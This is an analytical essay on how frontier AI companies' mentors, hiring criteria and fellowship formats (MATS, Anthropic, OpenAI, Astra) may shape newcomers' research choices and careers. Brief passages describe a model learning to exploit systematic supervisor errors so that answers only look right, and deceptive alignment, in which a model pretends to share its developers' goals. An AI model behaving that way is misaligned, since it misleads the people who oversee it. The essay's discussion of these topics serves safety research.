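The division of labour is clearer for *Thought Anchors*, a paper from Nanda's stream at MATS. In it, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) set out to measure which sentences in a language model's written reasoning matter most. One way is resampling, in which the model rewrites its reasoning from a given sentence onward many times and researchers check how much the final answers change.

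According to the paper's statement of contributions, Arthur Conmy, who works with Nanda at Google DeepMind, proposed the resampling method, and Nanda was the main supervisor. The two first authors, Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, contributed to the research, engineering and writing. They thanked other members of Nanda's stream for brainstorming sessions and Stefan Heimersheim for ideas about experiments.

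A company researcher therefore influenced the work substantially by supplying a central method. But people apply to Nanda's stream to do interpretability, so a good method for doing it doesn't move them out of the area they chose. Counting either paper as a case of steering would require knowing what its first authors would have worked on under another mentor.

### Time, money and access

Programme length limits the choice of project more than anything in a company's terms. MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks, while the companies' own fellowships are longer, at four months for Anthropic (down from six in the pilot) and nearly five for OpenAI. The pressure to pick a project that will be finished on time therefore comes from the format. It eases in MATS's extension, when MATS (2026) expects fellows to work with "high autonomy", although many will by then have a half-finished project to complete.

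The format also requires fellows to explain their work to their peers. In the discussion of *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, one commenter advised that a fellow should be able to explain a project, with its background and motivation, to anyone else in the programme in about three minutes. Otherwise, the project was "probably either too vague or too esoteric". Another commenter thought this would be bad advice in interpretability, where many good projects depend on concepts that outsiders don't know. The rule would be even harder for Demski's fellows to meet, and it would push them toward legible work even if every mentor in the programme came from a university.

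Compute budgets, the money for running and training models, are similar inside and outside the companies. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month per fellow, or roughly $60,000 over four months. MATS offered $8,000 a month for autumn 2026, according to its announcement, or about $18,000 over ten weeks. For winter 2027, it raised the limit to $16,000 a month for technical tracks, or about $44,000 over twelve weeks, and kept it at $8,000 a month for other tracks.

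These sums are too small to train anything like a frontier model, but they pay for many small experiments. They help people whose work uses a lot of computing power more than people who mainly need time to think. MATS's monthly limit is now slightly above Anthropic's, so this advantage for experiments comes from the fellowship format and its funders rather than from anything specific to the mentor's employer.

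The employer sets the limits on access to models. Company fellows mostly have to use tools that are also available to outsiders, so they can't run experiments that need a company's unreleased models or training runs. These limits don't discourage theoretical work.

Access to a company's data could also draw people toward its problems. The sample projects in OpenAI's MATS stream include monitoring studies that use production data, meaning data from real use of its models, and tools built around Codex, its coding agent. An outside mentor would struggle to offer the monitoring studies. Access to production data gives fellows more projects to choose from, but the added projects all concern OpenAI's products.

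Whether fellows need approval before releasing results is harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want public outputs, but their announcements don't include a rule about who must approve them. The closest documented restriction is a government body's rule on collaborators. An earlier version of MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* said fellows could work with outside researchers, subject to their mentor's approval and "any necessary agreements".

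Anthropic's publication figures don't settle whether the company holds back fellows' papers. Anthropic stated in a job advertisement that over 80% of fellows "in our previous cohorts" produced papers. A later version, which the University of Chicago reproduces, attributes the figure to "one of our earlier cohorts". Anthropic now says that over 65% of all fellows since early 2025 have published work. Up to 35% may therefore have published nothing from their fellowship. Some of them probably started too recently, and some projects must have failed. This group would also include any fellows who published nothing because the company held their papers back.

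### Anthropic's list of recommended directions

Anthropic also influences topics before anyone pitches. People often ask the company what researchers can do today that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. To answer this in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought important, and sorted the replies into categories. The main ones are evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment, understanding what models are "thinking", AI control, scalable oversight (how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) and robustness to attack.

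Anthropic calls its list of research directions a "tasting menu" and says it is neither comprehensive nor a list of what the company is working on. It would like to see progress in many of these directions but doesn't have the capacity to invest in them itself. That is a fair reason to publish the list, and newcomers without a mentor may find it useful. However, Anthropic also refers fellowship applicants to the list for a fuller account of the research areas it is interested in, so for them it is a guide to what a mentor might welcome.

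The list includes conceptual problems but often turns them into experiments. Scalable oversight is an example. Suppose R is the score that human supervisors give a model's answer, and R* is the score the answer deserves. The difference, R − R*, is the supervisors' error. The model can do little to exploit random errors, but if the errors are systematic and the model is capable enough to predict them, training on R can teach it to give answers that only look right. Anthropic wants techniques for constructing a score, R′, that is closer to R*.

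A theorist might ask under what conditions anyone could construct R′, given that nobody can observe R*. Anthropic suggests building testbeds in which researchers do know R*, so that they can introduce errors and measure how well a technique corrects them. Both approaches are reasonable, but the testbed is much easier to finish in four months, and its results are easier for a developer to use. The testbed's usefulness depends on whether the introduced errors resemble the ones that supervisors of a much more capable system would make, which is partly a theoretical question.

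The mentors' employer chose the problems on this list, since Anthropic's researchers wrote it with AI developers in mind. Other organisations also have agendas. ARC publishes its agenda on its blog, and UK AISI's fellows choose from its current priorities. Anthropic's probably reaches more newcomers, because the company has more mentors and its own fellowship. A fellow who reads the list before applying may already want to work on the problems that mentors propose at the pitch session.

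## How hiring criteria affect what fellows choose to work on

Fellows often choose projects with the next job in mind, so employers' preferences could change what newcomers work on without any company mentor's help.

MATS has asked employers whom they want to hire twice, in 2024 and in late 2025.

### The 2024 interviews

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between half an hour and two hours each. MATS promised anonymity, so its published summary doesn't link any view to a particular company. The summary uses MATS's division of researchers into Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers.

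Safety teams at frontier companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning. These teams had a long backlog of experiments and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also needed very good programmers, because weaker ones can easily get lost in the enormous codebase of a company like OpenAI.

Few organisations of any kind were looking for Connectors, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. Most small non-profits had formed around one Connector's idea, so they needed people to test it. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many of the people offering them didn't have good ones. Academics rated Connectors more highly than the companies did,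 but they too mostly wanted Iterators, and funders preferred proposals within a few established directions.

A theorist whom Anthropic turned down for lack of experimental work would therefore have had similar trouble getting hired at a non-profit with eight staff. The companies' hiring criteria were not unusual, but the companies may still have had more influence on fellows' choices because they had more money and prestige.

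One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The criticism is fair, because some Connectors are most useful as founders, and interviewers can't ask an organisation that doesn't exist yet whom it would hire. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founders. It had also restricted the study to technical safety research and, within that, favoured theory with a strong basis in experiments, so the study was unlikely to find much demand for pure theory.

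MATS noted that most Connectors know how to design and run experiments, so the category isn't limited to theorists. Its examples included Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. Connectors differ from Iterators mainly in using their own theories to decide which experiments are worth running. The low demand for Connectors was bad news for most theorists and for experimenters who wanted to start a new line of research.

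The study also affected admissions. MATS concluded that it should weight its intake toward Iterators, who are comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. It also warned that judging Connectors by their short-term output would hold back their development, and said they needed something closer to a residency than a bootcamp. Employers' preferences can thus affect which kinds of fellows are admitted, before any fellow has met a mentor.

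### The late-2025 interviews

MATS studied the subject again in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Teichman also analysed the interviews and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The sample, the interviewer and some of the questions had changed since 2024, so differences between the two studies are only a rough guide to how demand has changed.

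Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the daily work of running experiments. Over two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution. Answering a reader's question about the study, Teichman added that companies already wanted something closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extremely good research taste. MATS's Ryan Kidd also discusses this change in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, where one reason given is that coding agents have made the engineering easier.

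Planning a career around this forecast would be unwise. When the reader asked, MATS hadn't formally checked whether the 2024 report had held up, and interviewees in 2024 had disagreed about future needs. A fellow who will be looking for work in six months also has to care more about what employers want now than about this forecast.

The forecast is also less encouraging for theorists than it may sound. In 2024 MATS described Connectors as people who connect experiments and theory, while the later study describes them as people who create entirely new research paradigms. Someone could do either without proving a theorem. If AI agents can run a hundred experiments overnight, employers will value people who know which hundred to run, and those people may well be experimenters with good judgement. The mathematician who wants to study trust between reasoning processes would benefit only if employers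 also came to value the theory.

### What the companies ask for

Job advertisements are a useful check on the interviews because they show what companies tell applicants directly. They mostly agree with what MATS heard.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a job building and running machine learning experiments. Anthropic looks for significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research, and people who "prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts". All interviews for the role are in Python. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, posted on 30 June 2026, has the same criteria. A fellow who has spent three months working alone on a definition of trust would have little to show on any of these points.

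OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role is for people who have hands-on experience with large models, can work without close daily supervision, and are comfortable "turning ambiguous research questions into measurable experiments". OpenAI also wants mathematical rigour and accepts success in mathematics contests as evidence of technical ability. A mathematician would have a chance, but would probably have to learn to train models.

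OpenAI puts less weight on the subject of a candidate's past work when hiring for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role. It wants "strong executors with excellent judgment" and doesn't require experience in safety or alignment. For a job like this, a fellow gains little by choosing a topic that OpenAI already works on. A well-run experiment on another topic might help just as much, though a proof probably wouldn't.

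Google DeepMind's advertisement fits the pattern least well. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) tell applicants that the company's AGI safety team has "no one 'type'" in mind. The team's work tends to start from conceptual arguments about future AI, because Google DeepMind expects that much of the research on current systems won't apply to the ones that pose serious risks. One of the team's examples is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a judge can assess answers too difficult to check directly. Someone who can think clearly about such proposals should appeal to this team more than the 2024 interviews suggest.

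Google DeepMind says its researchers must be fairly skilled engineers, and its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* role requires at least three years' experience in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. But the company now mostly cares how productive people are with strong coding agents. It allows agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who refuse to use them to fail. A mathematician with good ideas and a good coding agent may now need less preparation than in 2024.

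*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that research of all kinds made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in early March 2026. Fellows are therefore competing for a small part of each company's hiring, though Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing might lead to ten hires or none. Much of the safety work at frontier companies is also not open to fellows, because it consists of building safety techniques into products. According to Teichman's interviews, companies fill those roles largely with engineers they already employ.

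Entry-level jobs are also scarce elsewhere. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, includes jobs outside research, and leaves out jobs filled without advertising.

### Why a mentor's reference matters so much

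Teichman found that the most important hiring signal was having worked directly with the candidate or, failing that, a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Employers learned more from these than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

Many employers hire only people who can already work with little supervision, because supervisors are in short supply. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. If a new hire turns out to need constant help, the organisation loses part of a senior researcher's week as well as a salary, and extra funding won't easily replace that time.

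These people are hard to identify from a CV. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical research programmes that year. Many will have a paper. If it has five authors, an employer can't tell from it who had the idea or how often the mentor had to rescue the project, but the mentor knows.

An example with invented numbers shows how much better a mentor's endorsement can be than a paper for identifying independent researchers. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates can work independently. Of those 20, 16 have a paper, but so do 40 of the other 80. An employer who picks someone with a paper then has a 16 in 56 chance, or 29%, of getting an independent researcher. Now suppose mentors strongly endorse 16 of the 20 and only 8 of the other 80. An employer who picks someone with a strong endorsement has a 16 in 24 chance, or 67%.

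The endorsement is useful only because the mentors don't endorse most of the other fellows. If they endorsed everyone, the employer would be back at 20%. Employers complained to Teichman about academic references for this reason ("every professor says their students are brilliant"), and they gave much more weight to assessments from AI safety researchers whose standards they knew.

A company mentor has an advantage here because the hiring manager may be a colleague who has read the mentor's earlier assessments, or may even be the mentor. But a mentor at Redwood whom Anthropic's researchers know and trust can help a fellow nearly as much, because the advantage comes from the employer's trust in the mentor.

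The reference also gives mentors influence over fellows that they may not intend. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS noted that fellows sometimes avoid telling mentors about problems because mentors evaluate them for the extension and possibly for outside funders. A fellow who is afraid to admit being stuck may also be afraid to turn down the mentor's favourite project. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens, and the same fear could affect a fellow whose mentor is a theorist.

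References could also make slow work less risky for fellows. Even if a fellow has nothing to publish, a mentor can write that the fellow thinks carefully and abandoned three bad definitions for good reasons. An employer is more likely to believe this from a trusted mentor than from the fellow, though it helps only if some employer wants a person like that.

Employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some nevertheless proposed four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A candidate could run a decent experiment in four weeks but would rarely get far with a new theory.

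### What alumni say helped them

Former fellows have a somewhat different view of what MATS did for them. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Asked how the programme had helped, they gave these answers:

| What helped | Number of alumni |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
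| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill was the most common single answer in the survey, although MATS's commentary describes connections and a stronger résumé as the dominant answers. That description is more accurate if the answers about getting noticed are combined. Résumé, connections and references account for 75 of the 126 answers, more than twice as many as skill.

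The alumni chose whether to respond, and MATS warns that the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. It probably leaves out people who couldn't find a job because they lacked a good reference. MATS also doesn't say how many people answered this question, so comparing the counts with one another is safer than converting them to percentages of all respondents.

The modest count for references is consistent with the hiring managers' accounts, because candidates seldom learn what a mentor said in private or how much it mattered. They may credit their skill for an offer that a mentor's phone call decided. Hiring managers have the opposite bias, because they know what persuaded them but not how the candidate became good enough to recommend.

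### Fellows who already wanted to work at frontier companies

Some fellows would have aimed for a frontier company whoever their mentor was. Before a career fair in the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows which organisations they most wanted there. The top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and MATS had seen a similar pattern the previous summer.

MATS thought the fellows' research explained much of this. About 44% of them worked on interpretability, 17% on oversight or control, and only 8% on agent foundations. Some of the leading teams in the first two areas were at the companies. But a reader of the survey pointed out that fellows' career plans may also influence their research, because people who want to work at a frontier company have a reason to take up the research it does.

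The survey is weak evidence, since only 23 of the 63 fellows answered it, and fellows may want to meet a company at a career fair without wanting to work there. Some may also have picked up their interest in the companies from their mentors, because they answered after MATS had admitted them. A survey of applicants, including those MATS rejected, would be a much better test of whether the preference came before the mentoring.

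Mentors' ratings from the same winter are weak evidence that career-minded fellows were more common in company streams. Mentors scored each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk out of 10. Among fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier company, compared with 27% of the rest. MATS suggested that company mentors might have rated more strictly, had less committed fellows, or both. The low-scoring group was only about eight people, so two or three different ratings would have changed the 63% figure substantially.

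At the end of MATS's winter programme, fellows named their publication record more often than any other obstacle to a career in AI safety. Fewer named it than at the start, however, whereas the number had risen during the previous summer's programme. MATS attributed this difference to the winter fellows concentrating more deliberately on a publishable project, instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish. If this is right, fellows were already fitting their research to the job market in a programme where most mentors didn't work for a frontier company.

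### When the mentor wants slow thinking

Richard Ngo, who mentors fellows at MATS, argued in a public discussion of the program that even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, the fellows' careers will benefit most from legible projects.

Ngo started in the field as an intern with Owain Evans in 2017, and mostly sat and thought about AI safety for three months. The internship produced some blog posts, but nothing an employer would have found especially easy to evaluate. Ngo believes it encouraged deeper thinking later on, though Ngo admits it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. By contrast, Ngo thought most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session were fairly shallow and few were heading toward a deep understanding of how intelligence works.

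This was a quick impression of other people's posters, and a shallow project can be a sensible way to begin. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that impression. A fellow who believes the mentor is right about slow thinking may still decide to run an experiment, because the fellow, not the mentor, will be looking for a job in the autumn. The mentor may also leave the fellow freer to follow the job market by not setting a project.

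Ngo responded by choosing fellows for one cohort who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce visible output. Ngo did not yet know how well this would work.

Ngo's approach protects slow thinking within one stream, but fellows elsewhere still have an incentive to produce quick results. It may also favour people who can afford to ignore that incentive, such as those with savings or a job to return to. A talented theorist who needs a salary by October might reasonably still feel the pressure Ngo was trying to avoid. That theorist would need a job or a longer grant that doesn't depend on a quick result.

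### A model of two projects

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive could be, and which remedies would weaken it most. All the probabilities are invented.

Suppose a fellow can run an experiment or work on theory, and wants a research job soon afterwards. The experiment has a 70% chance of producing a presentable result, and the theory project has a 20% chance. With a presentable result, the chance of getting a job is 40% for the experimenter and 30% for the theorist, since fewer employers want theory. Without a presentable result, the chance is 10% for both.

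If *p* is the chance of a presentable result and *j* is the chance of a job with one, then:

chance of a job = *p* × *j* + (1 − *p*) × 0.10

- Experiment: 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.31
- Theory: 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.14

Running the experiment more than doubles the fellow's chance of getting a job. No mentor has recommended the experiment, and the calculation doesn't include the mentor's employer.

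Two changes might help the theorist. Employers could value theoretical results as highly as experimental ones, which would raise *j* to 40%. Or the fellowship could last longer, which might raise *p* to 50%.

| Theory project | Chance of a result | Chance of a job with a result | Overall chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Employers value theory equally | 20% | 40% | 16% |
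| More time | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Both changes | 50% | 40% | 25% |

Persuading employers to value theoretical results more adds only 2 percentage points by itself, because four in five theorists have no result to show them. Giving theorists more time adds 6 points. Doing both adds 11 points, more than the sum of the separate gains, because more theorists then have a result and each result counts for more with employers. The experiment still leads by 6 points because it remains more likely to work.

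With these numbers, giving the theorist more time closes about a third of their 17-point disadvantage by itself, while equal treatment by employers closes about an eighth by itself. If the real numbers are similar, a company that wanted more theorists would achieve more by paying for longer projects than by praising theory in its job advertisements. But if theory had a 60% chance of a result and employers almost never hired theorists, changing employers' preferences would matter more.

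The 70% figure is at least plausible. MATS reports that 75% of the fellows in its spring 2024 extension published results as a paper, a forum post, code or something similar. Of those, 57% had work accepted at a conference. These fellows had four extra months and had already passed a second round of selection, so a typical fellow would probably do worse after the main programme alone. The published summary doesn't separate theory from experiments, so it can't be used to check the 20% figure.

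Fellows differ in how good they are at each kind of work, which the model leaves out. A strong mathematician might have a 50% chance of getting a result in theoretical work and only a 30% chance with an experiment. Their chance of a job is then 20% with theory and 19% with the experiment, so they can follow their interests with little effect on that chance. The incentive most affects people who could do either kind of work.

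It also leaves out crowding. If every fellow runs experiments, employers will have more experimenters to choose from, and each one's chance of a job should fall. But even if the 40% fell to 20%, the experimenter's overall chance would be 17%, still higher than the theorist's 14%.

The fellow in the model cares only about getting a job soon. Real fellows also care about doing important work, and some would accept worse odds of getting a job to do it. A theoretical result that comes five years later could matter more than a dozen quick papers, both to the field and to the fellow's career, but it has no value in the model.

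This calculation also leaves out references, which could change the result considerably. Suppose a trusted mentor's strong reference raises the chance of a job without a presentable result from 10% to 25%, whichever project the fellow chose. The experimenter's overall chance rises to 35.5% and the theorist's to 26%, which cuts the gap from 17 percentage points to 9.5. The theorist gains more because they are more likely to finish without a presentable result. A company mentor could therefore make theory a safer choice for a newcomer by being willing to vouch for unfinished theoretical work, provided the mentor's colleagues would act on the recommendation.

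## How many fellows join their mentors' employers

Measuring how often fellows join their mentors' employers requires knowing who mentored each fellow, where the mentor worked at the time, and where the fellow went afterwards. Fellowships mostly publish only where fellows went, usually as one total for the whole field. Anthropic's own fellowship comes closest to providing a measure, because almost all of its mentors work for Anthropic.

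### Anthropic's hiring figures

Anthropic has published three similar percentages, which count different things.

| When | Anthropic's figure | Who it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40% of the first cohort | Fellows whom Anthropic hired full-time |
| Advertisements closing January 2026 | Over 40% in previous cohorts | Fellows who received a full-time offer |
| Call for the January 2027 cohort | Over 35% from past cohorts | Fellows who joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |

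The first figure comes from a Twitter post of 11 December 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). Anthropic had planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 people, so 40% would be four to six hires. One more or one fewer hire would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

About a month later, Anthropic gave a figure for offers, 40%, when advertising for its next safety fellows, and it used the same sentence to recruit security fellows. Some people turn offers down. The two percentages probably cover different cohorts, so dividing 35 by 40 does not reliably show that seven in eight accept.

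The latest figure is the most useful because it counts people who took the job and includes more than one cohort. But Anthropic doesn't specify which cohorts are "past", so we can't tell how many of the 200 or more people who have taken part since early 2025 it covers. Applying 35% to 200 people gives about 70 hires. If Anthropic excluded 80 of them because they were still in the programme or had only just left, the total would be about 42. If Anthropic included those 80, the final rate could be higher than 35%, since some of them may get jobs there later.

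Even the lower total would make the fellowship a major way into Anthropic's safety teams. Anthropic doesn't guarantee offers, but it tells applicants that strong performance may show they would be a good fit. A chance of more than one in three of joining Anthropic gives every fellow, including those who end up elsewhere, an incentive to do work that the company will value.

### What the MATS figures leave out

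In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on making AI more capable. In reply to a reader's question, MATS said that the 49% generally included people in safety jobs at frontier companies, so the figure does not distinguish between someone on Anthropic's alignment team and someone at a tiny non-profit.

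The 1.4% is one person. MATS first published 7%, or five people, then removed two who hadn't completed the programme in time and two who had answered after the cut-off. Including the two late answers would make it three people, or 4.1%. Two of the three told MATS they worked at Anthropic, at least one of them on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The third mentioned "AI safety-boosting startups", which doesn't sound like capabilities work.

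Later figures are broader. In 2025 MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked in AI safety or security. It counted more than 200 people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, five named organisations that are not frontier companies, and others it didn't name. It also reported that 10% of the same alumni had co-founded a safety or security start-up that was still active. Most recently, MATS reported that 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. The drop from 80% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are leaving the field, because the wording changed and the newer figure includes people who had less time to find a job.

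A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among MATS alumni at 8 to 1. The commenter wrote of "our alumni", and so presumably works at MATS. The ratio in the 2024 survey was higher, about 35 to 1. People who had gone into capabilities may have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme, and some alumni may have changed jobs since. If 80% of alumni work in safety and the 8 to 1 ratio covers the same people, about 10% work on capabilities.

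None of these figures accounts for who the mentor was. MATS would count a fellow as working in safety if they were mentored at Google DeepMind and then joined Anthropic, which is a frontier company but not their mentor's employer. It would also count a fellow who was mentored at Redwood and stayed there, even though they joined their mentor's employer and Redwood isn't a frontier company.

The count can also depend on when the survey is taken. Neel Nanda interned at DeepMind, took a first job at Anthropic, and now works at Google DeepMind, so a survey taken during the Anthropic job would not have counted the later return to DeepMind.

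In 2024 MATS told the same reader that it was researching where each of its alumni worked and would share the results separately. Those results, combined with a list of each fellow's mentors, would be enough to calculate directly the share of fellows who join their mentors' employers.

### Fellows with company mentors at MATS

In its description of the Anthropic stream, MATS says that people in the stream "often end up in long-term homes for safety research", such as Anthropic (the mentors' employer), Redwood (a non-profit) and OpenAI (a competitor). That description is consistent with almost any rate of hiring by Anthropic.

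The best available figure for Google DeepMind is Nanda's own count. By August 2025, he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, and seven of them (14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier companies. One of the seven, Arthur Conmy, leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind, so between one and seven of the 50 (2% to 14%) did interpretability research at Nanda's own company. The share hired there would be higher if any of the others had different jobs at the company. The 50 may also include people who were still being trained, which would lower the share.

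This is well below Anthropic's 35%. One likely reason is that the two programmes recruit for different purposes. Anthropic advertises for people who would be interested in a full-time job at the company, while Nanda offers to teach people to do good interpretability research, wherever they end up doing it. The two companies may also have had different numbers of vacancies. Either way, it would be a mistake to apply Anthropic's rate to company mentors in general.

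Many fellows who want these jobs don't get them, at least not quickly. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 responded. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Several had applied and been unsuccessful. One had found a technical job at a frontier company, though not in safety. A third of respondents were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had no job.

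Five months may be too short to judge by. Sara Price, a participant quoted in MATS's review of the extension, now leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentors in its MATS stream. So at least one of the 36 reached a frontier company's safety team, whether or not the follow-up recorded it.

### An estimate from public profiles

Public biographies offer a rough way to estimate the missing share. MATS publishes testimonials from former fellows, most of them with a short biography. Six of the biographies name both a mentor and somewhere the fellow later worked. The table compares the fellow's later workplace with the mentor's employer during the fellowship. (It assumes that Evan Hubinger was already at Anthropic in winter 2022–23, as MATS implies in one biography.)

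| Fellow | Mentor and employer at the time | Later workplace | Joined that employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina Panickssery | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Apollo Research | No |
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Timaeus | No |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | UK AISI | No |
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger, MIRI | A PhD, then Anthropic | No |
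| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, independent, then Nate Soares, MIRI | MIRI, then policy and forecasting groups | Yes, for a time |

Four of the six fellows had a mentor at a frontier company, and one of those four joined their mentor's company.

One in four is a very weak estimate, and the fellows' individual paths are more informative. Even if the four fellows were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The sample is also far from random, because MATS chose whom to feature and probably prefers founders and team leaders to people with ordinary jobs. It may therefore understate how many fellows take a job with their mentor's company.

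Panickssery's path fits the claim about company mentors. Under Hubinger in summer 2023, Panickssery worked on steering a language model by adding to its internal activations, published a prize-winning paper on it, and joined Anthropic as a research scientist. Anthropic has since named Panickssery as a potential mentor for its own fellows. Alex Cloud, who worked on subliminal learning as an Anthropic fellow, now works at Anthropic too and mentors at MATS. If former fellows choose and supervise new ones, a company's research preferences could pass through several generations of newcomers.

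During the fellowship, Hobbhahn decided that deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, was the biggest problem in the field and that nobody was building tests for it. Hobbhahn then founded an independent organisation, Apollo Research, to build them, and told Bergal that Hubinger, a company mentor, had been supportive. Hoogland's biography describes Hubinger's stream that winter as being about deceptive AI, so Hubinger may also have influenced Hobbhahn's choice of topic, which a count of fellows who joined Anthropic would not show.

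Hoogland was also in Hubinger's stream and became interested there in how AI systems develop during training. Hoogland went on to lead Timaeus, which studies this using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning. The stream evidently didn't prevent Hoogland from moving toward more theoretical, mathematical research, but one example can't show how common this is.

Treutlein joined a frontier company without having had a company mentor. Hubinger worked at MIRI while supervising Treutlein in summer 2022. Treutlein's follow-up paper was a theoretical study of scoring rules that reward honest predictions even when a prediction can influence the outcome. Treutlein then did a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024. Hubinger had moved to Anthropic by then. Treutlein may have followed a trusted mentor there,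 or both may have gone where the jobs were. In the second case, Anthropic attracted a theorist from a non-profit without the help of a company mentor.

### Astra and OpenAI

Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, two non-profits and two government bodies. As with MATS, the figure doesn't show how many joined each employer or how many stayed with their mentors.

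Non-profits, like frontier companies, hire Astra fellows whom their staff have mentored. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, and now leads a team there and mentors Astra fellows. Michael Chen worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. If non-profits hire their fellows at a similar rate to frontier companies, the two kinds of mentor differ mainly in what work their employers do and how many people those employers can afford to hire.

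OpenAI's fellowship has no placement record yet, because its first cohort doesn't finish until February 2027. Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, arrived by a different route. Wu joined a small Harvard group that met weekly to discuss threats to humanity's survival, took an interpretability bootcamp and later worked with ARC, a non-profit that does theoretical research. Wu then applied to frontier companies, and several people persuaded Wu to choose OpenAI. No company mentor appears in Bergal's summary of Wu's account.

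### Would the companies have hired them anyway?

A fellowship can have a high conversion rate while changing almost nobody's career. If a company hires 35 of the 100 fellows it mentored, its conversion rate is 35% whether it would have hired 30 of those 35 through ordinary applications or only five. The fellowship accounts for five of the hires in the first case and 30 in the second.

Some fellows might well have been hired without the fellowship. Anthropic chooses its fellows using references, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, much as an employer would. Conmy, who went from Nanda's mentorship to Nanda's team, had several good interpretability papers before the programme. Conmy says the mentorship added a fair amount, but a person with that record might well have got a job in the field without it.

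Other fellows start with little experience of interpretability, as did five of the eight in one of Nanda's 2025 cohorts. People like them would probably have been hired only years later, or not at all, if they had applied in the ordinary way. A fellowship lets the company find out whether they are good researchers.

Fellows' own accounts support this for some jobs. Adam Kaufman, who did MATS at Redwood and still works there, told Bergal that interning at Redwood was necessary for taking the full-time job. But the fellowship developed an existing connection. Kaufman had met Shlegeris at a student retreat before applying to MATS, and thinks a conversation there was probably decisive too. Bergal chose these accounts to illustrate the value of programmes that bring people into the field, and admits they are somewhat cherry-picked.

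Bergal's team also ran a larger survey in 2023, asking 329 people doing or likely to do work on catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists and MATS on only 2%. These results are poor evidence about MATS today, because MATS was still small in the years most answers describe and the team found respondents ad hoc. They are better evidence that many people had chosen a direction before they met any professional mentor.

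In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, only 8% of those who had got past the first round of interviews for a job said that the programme had contributed nothing to their progress. But a candidate whom the programme helped might still have got the job without it. Mentors were also not the only source of help. Of the alumni surveyed, 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows.

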